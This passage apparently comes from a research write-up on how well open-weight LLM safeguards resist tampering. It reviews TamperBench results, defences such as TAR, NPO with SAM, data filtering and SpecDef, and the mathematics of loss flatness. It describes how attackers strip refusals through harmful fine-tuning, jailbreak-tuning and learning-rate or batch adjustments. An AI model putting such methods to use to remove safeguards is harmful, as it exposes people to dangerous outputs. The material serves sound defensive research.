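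None of the attacks adds random noise to the weights or rounds them, so the benchmark omits both the change that smoothing theory covers best (noise) and the one where ZO steps seemed to help Llama-3 most (rounding). Fine-tuning on harmless data is the closest to noise because it does not target refusals, but it still follows a gradient. One of the two harmless-data tests also uses LoRA, which confines the change to a small subspace by training small added matrices instead of all the weights.

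An attack can fail because its settings don't suit the model, so Hossain and colleagues ran an automated search of 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that left the model useful. This is a much harsher test than averaging the trials. If each trial had an independent 5% chance of breaking a defence, at least one of the 40 would succeed 87% of the time.

TamperBench measures harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each reply from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. It measures usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before the attack. Such a model may agree to a harmful request but lack the ability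 to help with it.

### Every model failed

All 21 models had a harm score above 0.74 after their worst attack. For undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage, averaging 0.84 over all the models, while ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82. The embedding attack had comparatively little effect on the larger of these models. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, though much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35 after the two harmless tests and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

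Being larger did not protect the model either. In a smaller experiment, harmful fine-tuning with LoRA gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. A larger model is evidently not hard to attack, even though it may tolerate longer random noise vectors.

The harm score depends on how good a model's answers are as well as how often it refuses. After attacks, instruction-tuned Llama models refused about as often as their base versions but generally scored higher because they gave better answers. A defence can therefore lower the harm score by making the model worse at everything, without preserving more refusals.

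### How the defences compare

Hossain and colleagues tested ten defences. They used released weights for five and trained seven themselves, testing two both ways. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, had the best result among the released models. Its worst harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

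CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, preserved the model's usefulness. It reduced average harm after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious attacks.

Among the defences that Hossain and colleagues trained themselves, TAR lowered the average harm score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, but average harm was at least 0.70. The limit on lost usefulness means little at such low MMLU-Pro scores, because 0.08 is about 45 correct answers out of 560 and the limit allows a loss of four or five, which is less than chance variation.

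Some defences worked against a weaker attack that used fewer steps and mostly harmless data. When Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings against this attack, the harm score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full LoRA attack, every version of Booster and TAR in this experiment still had a harm score of at least 0.82. A defence could therefore help a developer who worries mainly about careless customers, even if it fails against a determined attacker.

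TamperBench doesn't describe any of its ten defences as using ZO training or adding Gaussian noise to the weights. The closest are T-Vaccine and LAT, which train a model to withstand disturbances to its internal representations. LAT chooses disturbances that do damage, so it is more like SAM than smoothing. A sensible start would be to run a ZO-trained model through the harmless fine-tuning tests, where smoothing is most likely to work. Models trained with SGD and with randomised smoothing would be needed for comparison, and all the models would have to be equally useful before fine-tuning.

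### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR prepares a model for the attacker's whole fine-tuning run, where SAM prepares it for a single step. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each training step, they copy the model and fine-tune the copies as an attacker would, for 64 steps. They then measure a safety loss T at the attacked weights and use its gradient to update the original weights. If the k-th simulated attack shifts the weights by δₖ, the update is

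x ← x − η [a · (average over k of ∇T(x + δₖ)) + b · ∇R(x)],

where R is a loss for keeping useful abilities, and a and b set the balance between the two. Like SAM, TAR ignores the fact that each δₖ would change if x did. This avoids having to differentiate through the entire attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that when T is the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, the attacker's loss rises sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack but soon falls again. When T instead rewarded the attacked model for being uncertain about the next word, training eventually blocked the attack at every step. A defence that only makes an attacker's first steps difficult may therefore achieve very little.

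In the TAR paper's own tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the TAR model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions averaged 35.2% after 26 attacks, compared with 64.9% for RMU. TAR also lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three WMDP subjects. It helped much less with refusals, where the average ASR after attacks was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model, and a score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

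Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR's protection against relearning in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They also re-tested RepNoise, which pushes the internal representations of harmful text towards random noise but does not smooth the loss over the weights. Both defences failed in some runs when almost the same attacks were repeated with different random seeds. Small changes to the fine-tuning software or the wording of the test prompts could also change the results drastically. A single successful defence run is therefore weak evidence, and the safety experiment with ZO steps has not yet included any attack runs.

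In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the attacker's learning rate. The table shows the average number of fine-tuning steps a model with eight billion weights took to reach 60% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. If the model never reached 60%, the table gives its accuracy after 510 steps.

| Attacker's learning rate | No defence | NPO | NPO with SAM | TAR |
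|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest | 93 | 51% | 46% | 31% |
| Second lowest | 30 | 66 | 73 | 126 |
| Middle | 20 | 46 | 46 | 76 |
| Second highest | 20 | 40 | 43 | 66 |
| Highest | 10 | 46 | 63 | 66 |

TAR resisted the attack longest, but it lasted the whole run only at the lowest learning rate. At the other four rates, adding SAM to NPO delayed the attacker by at most 17 steps, which is within the variation between runs. At the lowest rate, SAM lowered the final accuracy by five points, so it may help against an attacker who uses a very low learning rate.

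### Leaving the knowledge out

Unlearning and TAR start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to find suitable material and teach the model from scratch, whichever optimiser they use.

Even so, filtering did not stop the attacks that Rosati and colleagues tried. The filtered model started at 41% on the biology questions and passed 60% after an average of 126 steps at the highest learning rate. At the next highest rate it reached only 48% in 510 steps, but when they averaged each gradient over more examples, it passed 60% in about 200. The table uses a different model, so these figures do not show how filtering compares with TAR.

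Filtering also works better for harmful knowledge than for behaviour that a model should refuse. A model would write a threatening letter with the same skills it needs for ordinary letters, so a developer cannot filter those skills out and has to rely on refusals. ZO safety training leaves all such abilities in place, so an attacker who removes the refusals can use those abilities immediately.

### What a flat safety loss does to an attacker

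The hopeful argument assumes that a flat safety loss will slow an attacker down. But the attacker minimises a different loss, which can be steep where the safety loss is flat. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model either refuses a request, with probability p, or complies. Safety training lowers −log p, while the attacker lowers −log(1 − p). Write z = log(p/(1 − p)) for the log-odds of refusing. The two gradients with respect to the weights are then

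−(1 − p)∇z and p∇z.

At p = 0.99, the attacker's gradient is 99 times as long as the safety gradient. The safety loss is flat here because the model refuses so confidently, but that confidence does not make the attacker's first step smaller.

To slow it, training would have to shrink ∇z, which measures how sensitive the refusals are to the weights. Smoothing encourages this somewhat, because the trace of the safety loss's Hessian includes the term p(1 − p)‖∇z‖². But p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident, as in the RoBERTa example, so the penalty on sensitivity almost disappears once the model refuses reliably, unless σ is so large that many noisy copies of the model comply.

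Suppose training did shrink the attacker's gradient tenfold. Plain gradient descent would take a first step a tenth as long, but the attacker could multiply the learning rate by ten. Adam makes this correction automatically. It moves each weight by about

η · m/√v,

where m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Dividing every gradient by ten divides both m and √v by ten, so the step stays the same.

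Rosati and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from standard bounds on how many steps an optimiser needs. These bounds grow with the loss's largest curvature, because a sharper loss forces smaller steps. They therefore doubt that simply flattening the loss would help. Their own defence, SpecDef, instead makes the loss extremely sharp while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged, so fine-tuning at any workable learning rate breaks the model. At a high enough setting, it stopped every relearning attack in their main test. However, it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and they prove that an informed attacker can undo it by making the model larger.

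Flatness could still slow an attacker down if the loss is flatter in some directions than in others. Lowering the curvature tenfold along the direction the attacker needs makes gradient descent take about ten times as many steps, as in Xiao and colleagues' model of relearning. The attacker could normally compensate with a higher learning rate, but larger steps would be unstable if the loss is still sharp in another direction. Adam only partly solves this, because it rescales each weight separately and the flat direction may combine billions of weights.

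Noise in the attacker's gradients could also help the defender. If the noise in a gradient component is as large as the component's average, Adam's typical progress is about 0.71 of its maximum. If flattening reduces the average to a tenth of the noise, progress falls to about 0.10, roughly a sevenfold slowdown. The attacker can reduce the noise by averaging over more examples, but that takes more computation.

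Rosati and colleagues found signs of uneven flatness in existing defences. When NPO and RepNoise resisted an attack, the gradients became small and the loss stopped falling. But a modest increase in the model's curvature weakened this protection. At a learning rate where NPO with SAM had held accuracy to 41% for 510 steps, the attack now reached 60% in about 70. It took about 73 steps against NPO without SAM, so SAM's advantage had disappeared. The same change cut the attack on an undefended model from 100 steps to 20, so both defences still delayed the attack by about 50 steps. For most defences, averaging the gradients over more examples made little difference, which suggests that noise was not the main obstacle.

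### Flatness and harmless fine-tuning

A customer who fine-tunes on harmless data does not aim at refusals, so a flatter safety loss has a better chance of helping. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, first consider what would happen if such fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction. For a shift of length r in a model with d weights, the expected rise in the safety loss is about

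(r²/2d) · Tr F.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which here equals the Hessian of the safety loss if the model fits its safety data perfectly. The formula is the same as for Gaussian noise, so zeroth-order training would help if it lowered the trace.

Real fine-tuning follows a gradient, and Springer and colleagues show how this can damage refusals even if the gradient initially avoids the directions they depend on. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

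−tg + (t²/2)Hg,

where g is the initial gradient of the customer's loss and H is that loss's Hessian. The second term can bend the path into a direction that matters for safety. If Hg has a component k along that direction, and the safety loss has curvature λ there, the damage is

½λ(kt²/2)² = λk²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16. Halving λ halves the damage at any given time, but the customer then needs to train only 19% longer to do the same damage. Safety training with smoothing also can't directly control k, because k depends on the customer's loss. An attacker's gradient usually points towards the refusals from the start, in which case the damage grows with t² and halving λ means the attacker must train 41% longer to do the same damage.

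These formulas describe only the beginning of fine-tuning, but experiments confirm that the direction of the weight change matters. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on two sets of 100 examples from the same dataset of ordinary instructions. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the model's score rose from 1.11 to 1.76 with one set and to 3.70 with the other. They tried to predict the damage from how much each weight change overlapped with the sharp directions of the safety loss. This worked fairly well when they trained all the weights, but not with LoRA.

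Flatness also may not survive fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that safety training flattens the safety loss, but that harmless fine-tuning makes it sharp again in the model's later layers. This sharpening disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. A developer who measures flatness only at release could therefore miss the sharpness that a customer's fine-tuning creates.
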